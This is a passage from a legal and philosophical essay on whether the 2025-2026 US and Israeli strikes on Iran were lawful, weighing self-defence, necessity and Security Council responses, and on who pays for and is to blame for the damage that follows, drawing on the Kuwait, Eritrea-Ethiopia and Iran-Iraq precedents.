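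The same argument was weaker in February 2026. Before the new strikes, Schmitt and two colleagues had concluded that no similar justification was available, according to Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026). If February really was the last window, it follows that June 2025 was not. A defender of the strikes can answer that legality depends on what a government could reasonably believe at the time. But a test that lets governments claim a new last window after every raid does little to restrain them.

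*Legal Position* (2026), from the Jerusalem Institute of Justice, an Israeli advocacy group, makes the fullest case that the 2026 strikes were the last chance to stop Iran from getting a bomb. It claims that Iran had a "breakout capacity of zero" and that no time therefore remained. But being able to produce bomb material quickly is different from having a usable weapon and a decision to fire it, and the IAEA had no evidence that Iran was building a weapon.

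American officials gave several accounts of the danger. Trump said that Iran was going to attack first. Secretary of State Marco Rubio at one point suggested that Iran would have retaliated against American forces if Israel had attacked alone, though he later backed away from that explanation. Rubio's account would have been an awkward basis for claiming self-defence, because an ally's plan to start a war would have created the imminent danger to American troops.

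### Was there already a war?

The main US argument for striking Iran in February 2026 does not depend on an attack being imminent. In the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), its legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, describes the strikes as another round of an armed conflict that had been going on for years, and since June 2025 at the latest. If so, he argues, the United States did not have to show again that an attack was imminent, or even that further force was necessary and proportionate. Lawfire's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) draws on a similar argument by the American law professor Geoffrey Corn.

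The Israeli law professors Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany had given a more careful version in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025). They agreed that preventive self-defence is unlawful, but argued that Israel and Iran were already at war in June 2025. Iran had been substantially involved in attacks by Hezbollah, the Houthis and other armed groups, had fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel in two attacks in 2024, and kept threatening more. On this view, Israel escalated an existing war rather than starting a new one. They still held that the escalation had to be necessary and proportionate, but thought a state already under attack could act against a future danger earlier than a state at peace could.

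Critics dispute both the dates and the law. Trump had declared an "Official END" to the June war, and the State Department had listed it among the wars he had ended. Just Security also quotes the Secretary of Defense saying the June strikes had produced a ceasefire and ended the war. Cohen and Shany themselves found the argument harder to make in 2026, because the ceasefires had largely stopped the fighting and Iran's nuclear programme was further from a weapon.

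The legal objection is that "armed conflict" is a term from the law on how to fight. That law has to apply as soon as there is anyone to protect, so capturing a single soldier can be enough to start an armed conflict. Whether a state was entitled to use force is a separate question. Russia was arguably already in an armed conflict with Ukraine when it invaded in February 2022, as Just Security points out, but that did not make the invasion lawful. Rubinstein relies on an earlier legal adviser, Brian Egan, who said that a state need not reassess imminence before every action in a continuing fight. But Egan was discussing armed groups, and he was describing a state that had lawfully resorted to force in the first place.

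Schmitt takes a middle position. He accepts that Israel and Iran were at war and would not make a state justify each operation separately, but he would require a new justification when the fighting changes character after a lull, as it did when Israel turned to nuclear sites. I find this more convincing than Rubinstein's version, which would let almost any pair of long-standing enemies restart a war whenever they liked. Rubinstein's version would also make lawfulness depend on when each side says the fighting began. For example, Iran's two large missile attacks on Israel in 2024 followed Israeli attacks, one on an Iranian diplomatic building in Damascus and the others on an Iranian general and leaders allied with Iran.

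### Defending an ally, and surviving

The United States also said that it was defending Israel. *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (US Mission to the United Nations, 2025) describes the American bombing that month as collective self-defence. *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (US Mission to the United Nations, 2026) repeats the claim for the second war and adds a claim of American self-defence. *The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026) reports that Israel invoked Article 51 in its own letter.

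A state may defend an ally only if the ally has a right to defend itself. Maria Kurando, a researcher writing for IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, concludes that the American claim of self-defence in 2025 therefore depended on whether Israel's was valid. Attacks by Iran's armed allies could support these claims only if Iran was sufficiently involved in the attacks. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that arming and supplying a group does not amount to an armed attack. It accepted that sending fighters, or being substantially involved in sending them, can amount to one if the violence is grave enough.

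Some defenders of the strikes go further and appeal to the survival of the state. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ said it could not decide whether using them would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's "very survival" was at stake. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice reads this as applying to force in general. But the court was discussing which weapons a state may use once it is defending itself, not whether it may use force before it faces an attack.

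Shany and Cohen consider a bolder argument, the old right of "self-preservation", which nineteenth-century states used to justify preventive war and much else. They think Israel may in effect be reviving it, because the Security Council did nothing about a government that had long sought Israel's destruction. But they call this "highly problematic", since any state could abuse such a right. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (Just Security, 2026) replies that most threatened states, including Ukraine and Taiwan, have too little military power to gain from such a right and depend on other states upholding the ban on using force.

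### Does secret sabotage count as force?

Article 2(4) makes no exception for secrecy, so secretly blowing up a plant is a use of force, just as bombing it openly is. Computer operations are harder to classify. The usual approach is to compare their effects with those of ordinary weapons. If an operation kills people or physically destroys equipment, most lawyers who accept this approach call it force. Stuxnet probably qualifies, because it wrecked centrifuges. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), an unofficial study of how international law applies to cyber operations, calls Stuxnet a use of force but reports that its experts disagreed about whether it was also an armed attack.

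The ICJ reserves "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, so a state can suffer unlawful sabotage and still have no right to respond with missiles. The United States rejects the distinction and holds that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defence. This disagreement matters for escalation because a government that expects its sabotage to draw a diplomatic protest may face an airstrike if the other government applies a lower threshold.

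Stealing designs is generally treated as espionage, not a use of force. It is less clear whether an operation counts as a use of force if it shuts a plant down for a month without breaking anything, or corrupts data and makes years of work useless. Even if it does not, it may violate the target's sovereignty or the rule against coercive intervention in its affairs.

A secret attack can also escape legal judgment. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice calls Israel's raid on al-Kibar in Syria a "legal blueprint" because the IAEA later concluded that the building had been an undeclared reactor. That conclusion does not address whether Israel could lawfully bomb it. Gill argues that because the raid was so secret, the muted reaction to it is not evidence that other states thought it lawful.

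### Can necessity excuse an unlawful strike?

A state that cannot claim self-defence might still plead necessity, a general excuse for breaking an international obligation. This excuse, which is separate from the necessity that self-defence requires, is set out in the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of another state. A state that helped to create the peril cannot use the excuse. That condition could weaken a plea by the United States, which in 2018 left the agreement that had limited Iran's enrichment.

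Most lawyers think the plea of necessity fails before those details matter. The same articles rule out excuses for breaching a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may not depart from it, and the ban on force is the standard example. A few writers confine this status to the ban on aggression, which would leave room to excuse minor uses of force, but a bombing campaign is too large to qualify. Even where necessity does excuse an act, the articles leave open whether the state must pay compensation for the loss it caused.

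Gill accepts that other states sometimes tolerate force that they do not regard as lawful. He suggests as examples the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, and perhaps al-Kibar. He argues that in each case there was almost no chance of a negotiated settlement, and the attacker used no more force than the emergency required. He doubts that the strikes of June 2025 met either condition. The 2026 war, which aimed to change Iran's government, fits them even less well.

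### Is the rule changing?

Governments criticised the attacks on Iran much less harshly than most international lawyers did. In June 2025 France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself, and Emmanuel Macron saw "a legitimacy" in destroying Iran's nuclear facilities but admitted that the American strikes had no legal framework. In 2026, according to Shany and Cohen, Canada and Australia supported the operation within hours. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand backed its political aims without judging its legality. Belgium's foreign minister said that the operation broke the rules but was justified for global security. Spain and then Italy called it unlawful. France criticised its legality but blamed Iran for the overall escalation. China and Russia condemned it, and the African Union condemned both the strikes and Iran's response.

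Shany and Cohen see signs here of an "illegal but legitimate" category, in which states tolerate a breach because they approve of its purpose or despise its target. But tolerance alone does not change customary law. States would have to accept a new rule as law, and changing a peremptory norm would require acceptance by nearly the whole international community. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying the strikes under international law would have little effect and that it was not the time to lecture allies. Those remarks reflect his politics and are weak evidence of what Germany believes the law to be.

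*Aggression, Plain and Simple* adds that neither attacker proposed a rule that it would let its enemies use. The nearest thing to one is a footnote in Rubinstein's memorandum, which suggests that the last effective opportunity to stop a hostile government from using a nuclear weapon comes before that government has one. On that reasoning, Israel could probably have defended its raid on Osirak, which the United States condemned. Yet Rubinstein expressly declined to rest the American case on imminence and argued instead from armed attacks that he said had already happened. He would not have needed to do so if the government had thought the old rule no longer applied.

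In March 2026 the Institute of International Law (2026) repeated its position that there is no right of preventive self-defence without an actual or "manifestly imminent" armed attack. *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn*, a letter published by Just Security, found no evidence of such a threat from Iran. The dispute is still over how broadly to interpret "imminent". Israel, Britain and Australia have supported the last-window reading, but they would not necessarily apply it to Iran in the same way.

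Enforcement has changed more than the rule. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned the first strike, with the United States voting in favour. In 2026 it adopted Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's "egregious" attacks on its Gulf neighbours (United Nations, *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets*, 2026). The United States could veto any similar condemnation of its own strikes.

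## What may the attacked state do, and who pays for the damage that follows?

A state whose plant has been raided may fire back only if the raid was unlawful. An American tribunal at Nuremberg held in 1949 that there can be no self-defence against self-defence. Otherwise, an invader would gain a right to defend itself once the invaded state fired back, and both sides could lawfully keep fighting.

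Most of the lawyers who wrote about the strikes on Iran thought them unlawful, and on their view Iran could lawfully use force against Israel and the United States. But if Israel's attack in June 2025 met Schmitt's last-window test, Iran had no right to fire missiles in reply. It is hard to imagine any government accepting that while its cities were being bombed. Each government judges its own case, so each claims self-defence and treats the other's next move as a new attack. Lawyers can use the rule to identify a wrongdoer afterwards, but it probably does little to stop a war in its first week.

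The right to use force can also pass from one side to the other during a war. If a state defends itself lawfully but then goes much further than its defence requires, the original attacker may resist the excess force. On this reasoning, the European Union's investigators found that Georgia acted unlawfully on the first night of the 2008 war but lawfully within days.

### Limits on the reply

Necessity and proportionality bind the host state too, so its response may go no further than stopping the attack or preventing the next one in the same campaign. The ICJ applied these conditions in 2003 to two American operations against Iran. In October 1987 the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms three days after a missile hit a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. In April 1988, after a mine damaged an American frigate, it attacked more platforms as part of a larger operation. The court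 held that neither attack on the platforms was lawful self-defence. The United States had not proved that Iran was responsible for the missile or the mine. It had also never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, which suggested that it had not considered destroying them necessary. The court added that the April 1988 operation as a whole was disproportionate to the mine strike, which had killed nobody.

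If the attack is over and no more are coming, striking back is a reprisal. Reprisals were once lawful within limits. In 1914 German troops raided Portuguese posts in Angola after Portuguese soldiers killed a German official and two officers at a fort called Naulilaa. Arbitrators ruled in 1928 that a reprisal had to respond to an unlawful act, follow a failed demand for redress and bear some proportion to the wrong, and that the German raids met none of these conditions. The UN Charter has prohibited armed reprisals since 1945, although governments still carry them out and call them self-defence.

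This is a problem for Iran's announced, bomb-for-bomb reply to the United States at Al Udeid in June 2025. Proportionality in self-defence depends on what is needed to stop an attack, whereas matching the number of bombs is how a reprisal is measured. Iran could argue that it expected more American strikes and was trying to deter them. Even so, the reply that did most to end the fighting is harder to defend in law than a longer campaign against the bases the bombers flew from would have been.

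A separate body of law protects civilians, and it binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. The host state may aim only at military targets and must call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. A state can therefore owe compensation for how it fought even if it had the right to fight. Hitting an enemy air base is not in itself a war crime, even when the state that does it had no right to fight.

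### When the reply lands in a third state

The dock workers in the example died in a state that had lent an airfield to the striking state's tanker aircraft. Under the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition, a state commits aggression if it puts its territory at another state's disposal and lets that state use it to commit aggression against a third. So if the bombing was unlawful and the lending state's government knew what the tankers were for, the attacked state has a respectable case for hitting the airfield while the tankers are using it.

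Hosting a foreign base or lending an airfield does not by itself make a state's commercial port a military target. The port might become one if the attacking state were landing munitions there. Even then, the attacked state would have to weigh the dock workers' lives against the military advantage it expected from striking the port.

Iran makes a version of this argument about the Gulf. At the Security Council in November 2026, the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), the bloc of six Gulf monarchies, said its members were not party to the war and had tried to spare the region from escalation. Iran's deputy ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, countered that countries in the region had "facilitated the US aggression against Iran" and must answer for it. The National's *GCC demands Iran pay full compensation for attacks on Gulf states* (2026) reports both speeches. Qatar also says it has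 stayed out of the war, according to the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula.

If American aircraft flew against Iran from a Gulf airfield with the local government's consent, and if the American campaign was unlawful, Iran could probably attack that airfield. That would not justify most of the attacks the GCC complains of, including those on civilian airports, oil and gas facilities, power stations, desalination plants and residential areas. Some of Iran's attacks, such as the one on Ras Laffan in Qatar, mirrored Israeli ones, but that does not justify them either. Even the arbitrators of 1928 would have required a reprisal to be directed at the state that had done the wrong.

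### What the Security Council said

On 11 March 2026, twelve days into the war, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2817 (2026)*, which Bahrain had proposed. The Council condemned Iran's attacks on the territory of the six Gulf monarchies and Jordan as "a breach of international law" and demanded that they stop immediately. It also called them armed attacks and affirmed a right of self-defence against them, which the Gulf states that later struck Iran could cite as legal justification. The Council did not mention the American or Israeli strikes. Iran's ambassador called this a "blatant misuse" of the Council, according to ARY News' *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026).

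Thirteen Security Council members voted for the Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran's attacks, and China and Russia abstained. China's ambassador said that he shared the Gulf states' concerns but that the text did not reflect the "root cause" of the conflict. Russia then offered a draft calling for "all parties" to stop fighting, without naming any. Four members voted for it, two voted against and nine abstained. According to Mishra (2026), in *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*, Latvia's ambassador agreed with the draft's aims but voted no because Russia was violating the same principles every day.

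The UN Security Council condemned attacks on the Gulf states' "territories" without distinguishing an air base from a desalination plant. Taken literally, that wording rules out Iran's argument about the bases. But the Council is a political body that gave no reasons and acted before anyone could have examined which bases the Americans had used. Its silence about the first strikes is also weak evidence about whether they were legal, because the United States could have vetoed any criticism of them. The vote is good evidence that governments think an attacked state may not spread a war to its neighbours' airports and gas plants, though it helps little in deciding who was responsible for the war.

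The UN Human Rights Council, a separate body of 47 states, took up the attacks later in March. The New Arab's *UN rights council demands 'reparation' for Iran strikes on Gulf* quotes the draft as demanding "full, effective and prompt reparation to all victims". The Council adopted its resolution by consensus and called the attacks "unprovoked and deliberate", according to JURIST's *UN Human Rights Council condemns Iran strikes on Gulf states* (2026). "Unprovoked" may be fair if it means that the Gulf states had done nothing to Iran, but it leaves out the strikes of 28 February, which were part of why Iran was firing missiles that month.

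No UN body has set an amount of compensation or created a tribunal to do so. In November the GCC was still demanding full compensation from Iran, and Iran appears to want compensation from the United States. The National reports that by then the UN's shipping agency had confirmed 134 incidents in and around the Strait of Hormuz, in which 25 seafarers had died. If anyone ever divides up these losses, they will probably look to three earlier attempts to decide what the state that started a war owes.

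### Iraq's bill for Kuwait

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. After an American-led coalition drove its army out, the Security Council declared Iraq liable for any direct loss that resulted from the invasion and occupation, and set up the UN Compensation Commission to handle the claims. The commission didn't have to decide who was in the wrong, because the Council had already done so.

The commission's governing council decided that "direct" loss included loss from "military operations or threat of military action by either side" between the invasion and 2 March 1991, and the UN Compensation Commission (1992) restated this rule. If an American bomb wrecked a Kuwaiti warehouse, Iraq owed the owner compensation. The reasoning is that the coalition was fighting lawfully to undo the invasion, so the damage it did counted as a result of the invasion.

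The rule also reached beyond Iraq and Kuwait. A panel of the UN Compensation Commission (1999) found no general bar on claims for losses elsewhere, though where a loss occurred affected whether it counted as direct. Another panel (UN Compensation Commission, 1999), ruling on transport companies, considered Saudi Arabia and Israel separately. Iraq had fired Scud missiles at Israel, which stayed out of the fighting. According to the Jewish news agency JTA, the commission approved payments to two Israeli families for Scud damage. It awarded the airline El Al $7 million for economic losses, a tenth of what the company had asked for.

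Iraq paid for what the armies opposing it did, but not for everything that went wrong during the war. The UN Compensation Commission warned companies that citing the "chaotic economic situation" after the invasion would not be enough. A panel whose findings appear in a casebook published by the International Committee of the Red Cross rejected claims for injuries inflicted by authorities or individuals outside Iraq's control. Those acts, it said, were not military operations and had no direct link to the invasion.

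The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Final Award* (2009) notes that the awards against Iraq came to about $52 billion, roughly 15% of the amount claimed. Less than half had reached the claimants by then, and the arbitrators doubted that much more would. But Iraq finished paying in January 2022, using its oil revenues.

### Eritrea's first attack

The war between Eritrea and Ethiopia is closer to the disputes in this area, because both governments had grievances and each said the other had started it. Their border near the town of Badme was unmarked, and patrols clashed there on 6 and 7 May 1998. Eritrea said eight of its soldiers died. On 12 May at least two Eritrean brigades with tanks and artillery took Badme, which Ethiopia administered. The war lasted until June 2000. The peace agreement that December set up a commission of five arbitrators to decide each government's claims against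 the other.

The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Partial Award* (2005) found Eritrea's attack unlawful. Eritrea argued that Badme was rightfully Eritrean, and a separate boundary commission had placed it in Eritrea. The arbitrators replied that a state may not settle a border dispute by force, even if its claim is valid. Eritrea also pleaded self-defence, but only on the last day of the hearing. The arbitrators held that small clashes between patrols, even fatal ones, were not an armed attack, and noted that Eritrea had never reported its operation to the Security Council as self-defence. Ethiopia had reported its response, which the arbitrators treated as self-defence.

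Ethiopia then argued that Eritrea should pay for the whole war. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission refused, saying that an unlawful first attack "does not create liability for all that comes after". It looked for damage that the attack had "proximately" caused, meaning damage connected closely enough to the attack for the law to hold the attacker responsible. The test was what Eritrea's leaders had foreseen, or should have foreseen, in May 1998. It reached quite far, because a government that decides to use force on a large scale has to think harder than usual about what could go wrong. But the arbitrators were wary of extending it to every conceivable result, because then it would exclude nothing.

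They applied the test separately to each front.

- In the west, where the war began, Eritrea should have expected Ethiopia to fight for Badme. It owed compensation for harm to Ethiopian civilians and their property until March 1999, when Ethiopia had retaken the area and the fighting moved into Eritrea.
- In the centre, the main road between the two capitals crosses the border at Zalambessa. Neither army could leave that road to the other, so Eritrea should have foreseen that the fighting would spread there.
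- In the east, the same reasoning applied to the road to the port of Assab. In nearby Dalul, a thinly populated desert district, the arbitrators relied on earlier military encounters as a sign that fighting would spread there too.

Ethiopia failed to prove that Eritrea had planned the later attacks in the centre and east along with the first one, but Eritrea still had to pay because a foreseeable spread of the fighting was enough. Eritrea was also liable for damage that either army's military operations caused without breaking the laws of war. The arbitrators found the UN Compensation Commission's practice on this point persuasive. The award also covered civilians who fled the fighting, although driving people from their homes through lawful military operations did not in itself breach the laws of war.

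Arbitrators had applied similar reasoning in the Naulilaa case. The German raids set off an uprising in Angola, and the tribunal counted the uprising as an injury that Germany "should have foreseen as a necessary consequence of its military operations" (cited in Notar 2007, *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission Decision 7 Regarding Jus Ad Bellum Liability*). The people who rose against the Portuguese were not under German orders, so the case supports holding an attacker liable for harm that others chose to do, if the attacker should have foreseen it.

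Tribunals have found some losses too remote to compensate, even if they were predictable. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission pointed to the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, which concerned warships built in Britain for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. In that case, the United States could not recover its higher insurance costs or the expense of a longer war. A later commission on American claims against Germany likewise refused to hold Germany liable for every loss "in consequence of the war".

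The awards were small. Ethiopia received $174,036,520, having claimed more than $1.5 billion for displaced people alone. Eritrea received $161,455,000 for itself and $2,065,865 for individual claimants, according to Opinio Juris' *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission Awards Final Damages* (2009). Ethiopia came out only about $10.5 million ahead, which it thought too little because Eritrea had started the war. The difference was small because the arbitrators held each side liable for its own breaches of the laws of war. The American Society of International Law's *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission* lists looting, the unlawful destruction of property and the improper detention or expulsion of civilians among the breaches they found.

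Poor evidence explains part of the shortfall, but the arbitrators also had reasons of principle. Both countries were among the poorest in the world, and the arbitrators recalled what reparations had done to Germany after 1918. They also worried that a state that starts a war unlawfully would have less reason to fight carefully if it had to pay for all the damage regardless. They doubted that the prospect of damages would deter a government from attacking. This doubt is plausible, but it weakens the argument that making attackers pay will prevent wars.

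The legal scholar Christine Gray argues in *The Eritrea/Ethiopia Claims Commission Oversteps Its Boundaries* (2006) that the arbitrators should not have ruled on the first attack, because the two governments had not clearly agreed to let them go beyond the conduct of the war. However, the agreement also covered "other violations of international law", and either government could have insisted on excluding the question. Eritrea's president objected to the ruling but said his government would respect it.

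### Who started the Iran–Iraq war?

In 1987, the Security Council called for an end to the Iran–Iraq War and asked the UN Secretary-General to explore whether an impartial body should inquire into responsibility for the conflict. Iran had long demanded such an inquiry. It dated the war from Iraq's invasion on 22 September 1980, while Iraq dated it from Iranian shelling of border towns earlier that month.

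The Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, asked both governments for their accounts and reported in December 1991. He found that nothing in the UN Charter or in any recognised principle of law or morality could justify Iraq's invasion, and that the invasion made Iraq responsible for the conflict. Even if Iran had encroached on Iraqi territory beforehand, he said, that did not justify Iraq's aggression. He awarded no compensation and saw no useful purpose in inquiring further.

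Pérez de Cuéllar's finding against Iraq may well be right, but making it carried little political risk. By December 1991 Iraq had invaded Kuwait, lost a second war and had no allies left on the Security Council. The finding is also crude, because it doesn't consider whether Iraq's liability should have ended before the war did. Iran had recovered most of its territory by the summer of 1982, but it refused a ceasefire and fought inside Iraq for six more years. The Eritrea-Ethiopia arbitrators ended Eritrea's liability in the west once the fighting had moved into Eritrea, so under their approach he would have had to ask whether Iraq should pay for those six years as well.

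### Applying the precedents to the port

The Kuwait precedent supports a rule that the unlawful attacker pays for direct damage caused by either side. Under the rule from Eritrea and Ethiopia, the attacker pays for the damage it should have foreseen, and each side also pays for its own breaches of the laws of war. Pérez de Cuéllar's report supports only a declaration that the state that first attacked unlawfully is responsible for the war. If the striking state's raid was unlawful, these three approaches apply to the five-step example as follows.

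| Loss | Kuwait | Eritrea and Ethiopia | Iran and Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enrichment plant | Striking state pays | Striking state pays | Striking state responsible; no sum |
| The striking state's air bases | Striking state bears its own loss | Striking state bears its own loss | Striking state responsible; no sum |
| The dock workers' deaths | Striking state probably pays, if the deaths are a direct result | Host state pays for an unlawful attack; striking state may also owe, if it should have foreseen one | Striking state responsible for the war; nothing specific on the port |
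| A foreign factory that closes because oil is dear | Nobody pays | Nobody pays | Not addressed |

If the raid was lawful, nearly all of these conclusions reverse. The host state's missile strike is then the first unlawful attack, so the host state pays for the air bases and the port and bears the loss of its own plant. Each precedent began from a finding that the first attack was unlawful, so none of them can be used to avoid the dispute over whether the raid was lawful.

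The entries for the dock workers are the least certain. In 1991 Iraq had both started the war and fired the missiles at outsiders, and the coalition was fighting lawfully when it caused the damage Iraq paid for. No panel therefore had to decide whether an invader must pay when its victim unlawfully attacks a bystander. The wording "military operations by either side" seems to cover the port, but it was written for a different case and offers limited support. The Eritrea-Ethiopia arbitration involved no third state, but its reasoning fits the port better because it allows both the host state and the striking state to owe compensation for the same deaths. The third state's government might recover less for its own losses if it had knowingly lent the airfield for an unlawful raid.

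In the Gulf, the attackers' liability depends largely on what the United States and Israel should have foreseen in February 2026. Iran had fired at an American base in Qatar eight months earlier, the kind of past encounter that the arbitrators relied on in Dalul. Analysts had warned for years about the Strait of Hormuz, and the geography is at least as strong evidence of foreseeability there as at Zalambessa. If the strikes were unlawful, there is a strong case that the attackers share liability with Iran for the damage of the first weeks. It is much harder to hold them liable for the Houthi offensive in Yemen that September, because it followed seven months of decisions by other people. The GCC may be right to call Iran "fully responsible", but that would not rule out the attackers' liability.

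### Why powerful states rarely pay

Iraq paid because it had lost a war, had no veto in the UN Security Council and sold its oil under the Council's control. Arbitrators made awards against both Eritrea and Ethiopia because the two states had agreed to arbitrate. A permanent member of the Council can veto an arrangement like Iraq's, and any state can refuse to arbitrate.

In 1986 the ICJ held that the United States had used force unlawfully against Nicaragua and owed reparation. The United States had stopped taking part in the case in 1985 and ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction that year. After the ruling, it vetoed a Security Council resolution that called for compliance. Nicaragua withdrew the case in 1991, while the court was still considering damages, after a government friendlier to Washington had taken office. Iran could sue the United States over the oil platforms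 only because of a 1955 friendship treaty, and the United States announced its withdrawal from it in 2018. Israel ended its own general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in 1985. Iran's acceptance, which dates from 2023, covers only disputes about state immunity, so the Gulf states could not use it to sue over the missiles.

A state that accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice is more likely to be ordered to pay for damage it causes. In 2022 the court ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) $325 million for its part in the war there. The sum was large for Uganda but far less than the damage, for which the DRC had claimed more than $11 billion.

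Governments blocked by a veto have begun to record losses in the hope of collecting compensation later. In 2023 the Council of Europe, with more than forty states and the European Union, set up a register of damage from Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia does not participate, and the register's supporters hope that frozen Russian assets will eventually help pay the claims. The Gulf states could keep a similar register of their losses from Iranian attacks. Claiming any of those losses from the United States would be harder, because several of those governments depend on it for their defence.

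## Does the retaliating state's own choice relieve the first attacker of blame?

Arbitrators have made attackers pay for fighting they should have foreseen, but owing money for a harm is different from being to blame for it. Many people feel that a state cannot be blamed for what its enemy decides to do. In the five-step example, the host state's leaders, not the striking state's, ordered the missile attack on the port, and they could have decided otherwise.

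The argument for clearing the striking state is short:

1. The host state's leaders freely chose to fire at the port.
2. A free and informed choice to do harm breaks the chain of responsibility, so nobody who acted earlier is responsible for that harm.
3. Therefore the host state alone is responsible for the dock workers' deaths.

A choice like the host state's is an intervening choice, because it comes between the first agent's act and the harm.

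### Where the argument comes from

The idea that a free choice breaks the chain of causation owes much to *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the Oxford legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Any harm depends on countless conditions, and they asked why people call only a few of these its causes. As Lipton explains in *Causation Outside the Law* (1992), they held that courts pick out causes much as everyone else does, by looking for something abnormal or for a deliberate human choice. A man who drops a lighted cigarette in dry bracken causes the forest fire if a breeze fans the flames, but if the flames are dying and a stranger pours petrol on them, the stranger causes it.

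Summers writes in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that psychology experiments support both parts of this account. But the experiments are evidence of how people pick out "the cause" of an event, not of who is to blame for it. Hart and Honoré themselves accepted that someone can be answerable for giving another person a reason or an opportunity to do harm, without having caused the harm.

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth went further and made the idea a principle of moral responsibility. In his *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981), terrorists threaten to destroy a city with a nuclear bomb unless Abrams tortures his mother to death. Abrams refuses, and thousands may die. Gewirth thinks that Abrams is right to refuse and is not responsible for the deaths. He appeals to the "principle of the intervening action". Under this principle, when A's act leads to a harm to C, A is not morally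 responsible for the harm if B acts in between, knowing the relevant circumstances, and either intends the harm or causes it recklessly. Gewirth argues that B's act is the more direct cause and, unlike A's, is sufficient for the harm as it actually occurs.

Gewirth also applies the principle to Martin Luther King, whose critics held him responsible for the riots and deaths that followed his civil rights marches. In Gewirth's view, the opponents who turned to violence were responsible. If the striking state is like King and the host state is like his opponents, then the striking state is not responsible for the deaths at the port.

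### Was the choice free?

Hart and Honoré held that a person who acts to save his own life, or because the law requires it, does not act freely enough to break the chain of causation, even if he acts deliberately. The English case of *R v Pagett* is an example. In 1980 David Pagett used his pregnant girlfriend as a shield and fired at armed police, who fired back and killed her. The Court of Appeal upheld his manslaughter conviction in 1983. According to tutor2u's summary, *Case: R v Pagett*, a third party's act breaks the chain only if it is free, deliberate, informed and independent enough of the accused's act for the law to treat it as the sole cause. The police had fired deliberately, but in self-defence against Pagett.

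A host state that fires on the air bases while bombers are still taking off from them is in much the same position as the police. If the raid was wrong and the reply justified, the intervening-choice argument would leave nobody to blame for the deaths at the bases, because the host state would have done nothing wrong and its decision to fire would have cleared the striking state.

Firing the missile at the port defended nobody. The host state's leaders might say that their public demanded revenge, or that any government would have done the same. Such pressure makes a choice easier to predict, but the choice is still free. So the first step of the argument, that the host state chose freely, holds for the port but not for the air bases. Whether the striking state can be cleared of blame for the port depends on whether the host state's free choice ends the striking state's responsibility for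 what followed.

### Does a free choice break the chain?

Gewirth's verdict on King is attractive, but perhaps not because of the principle. King had a right to march, and his cause was just. Suppose instead that an agitator organises a march through a crowded district because he hopes his opponents will riot and kill bystanders. The rioters choose as freely as King's opponents did, but few people would say the agitator had no responsibility for the deaths. He differs from King in his reason for running the risk.

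In *Gewirth's absolutism* (2007), Michael Green, who taught Gewirth's article at Pomona College, tested the principle on two variations of the Abrams case and thought it failed both. In the first, the terrorists demand only that Abrams apologise on the radio, and he refuses out of pride. The principle would still clear him of the city's destruction. In the second, Abrams gives in and tortures his mother to death. Read literally, the principle then clears the terrorists of her death, because he knew what he was doing and intended it. A defender could restrict the principle to cases in which the first agent is protecting someone's rights. But then the striking state would have to show that its raid was justified before it could use the principle, and whether the raid was justified is usually the point in dispute.

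In war, the principle also has the odd consequence that a first attacker has less to answer for the more brutally its enemy retaliates. Suppose the host state aims a missile carefully at an air base, but the guidance fails and the missile kills forty people in a nearby village. Nobody intended those deaths or was reckless about them, so the principle leaves the first attacker responsible for them. If the host state had aimed at the village on purpose, the first attacker would be responsible for none of the deaths.

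Gewirth accepts that foresight can be enough for responsibility when no other person's choice intervenes. He says that manufacturers who know their chemicals will kill people are responsible for the deaths, even if they only wanted to make useful products. Why should it matter so much whether the foreseen deaths come about through another person's choice or through a polluted river? One answer is that a person, unlike a river, could have done otherwise, and that blaming the first agent ignores this. That would be a good reply to someone who wanted to excuse the host state, but one can hold the striking state responsible without excusing the host state.

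*Provocateurs*, by the legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan (2013), discusses a disagreement between the criminal law theorists R. A. Duff and Michael Moore about how far people are responsible for wrongs they foresee others committing. Duff thinks that what someone else will do is sometimes none of one's business. A doctor may prescribe contraceptives to a teenager on purely medical grounds, even if she knows that this may make underage sex easier, but if she prescribes them to encourage it, she has made it her business. Moore accepts that people may take risks with their own safety, but denies that they may take the same risks with other people's, for example by sending a jogger across Central Park at night to fetch cigarettes.

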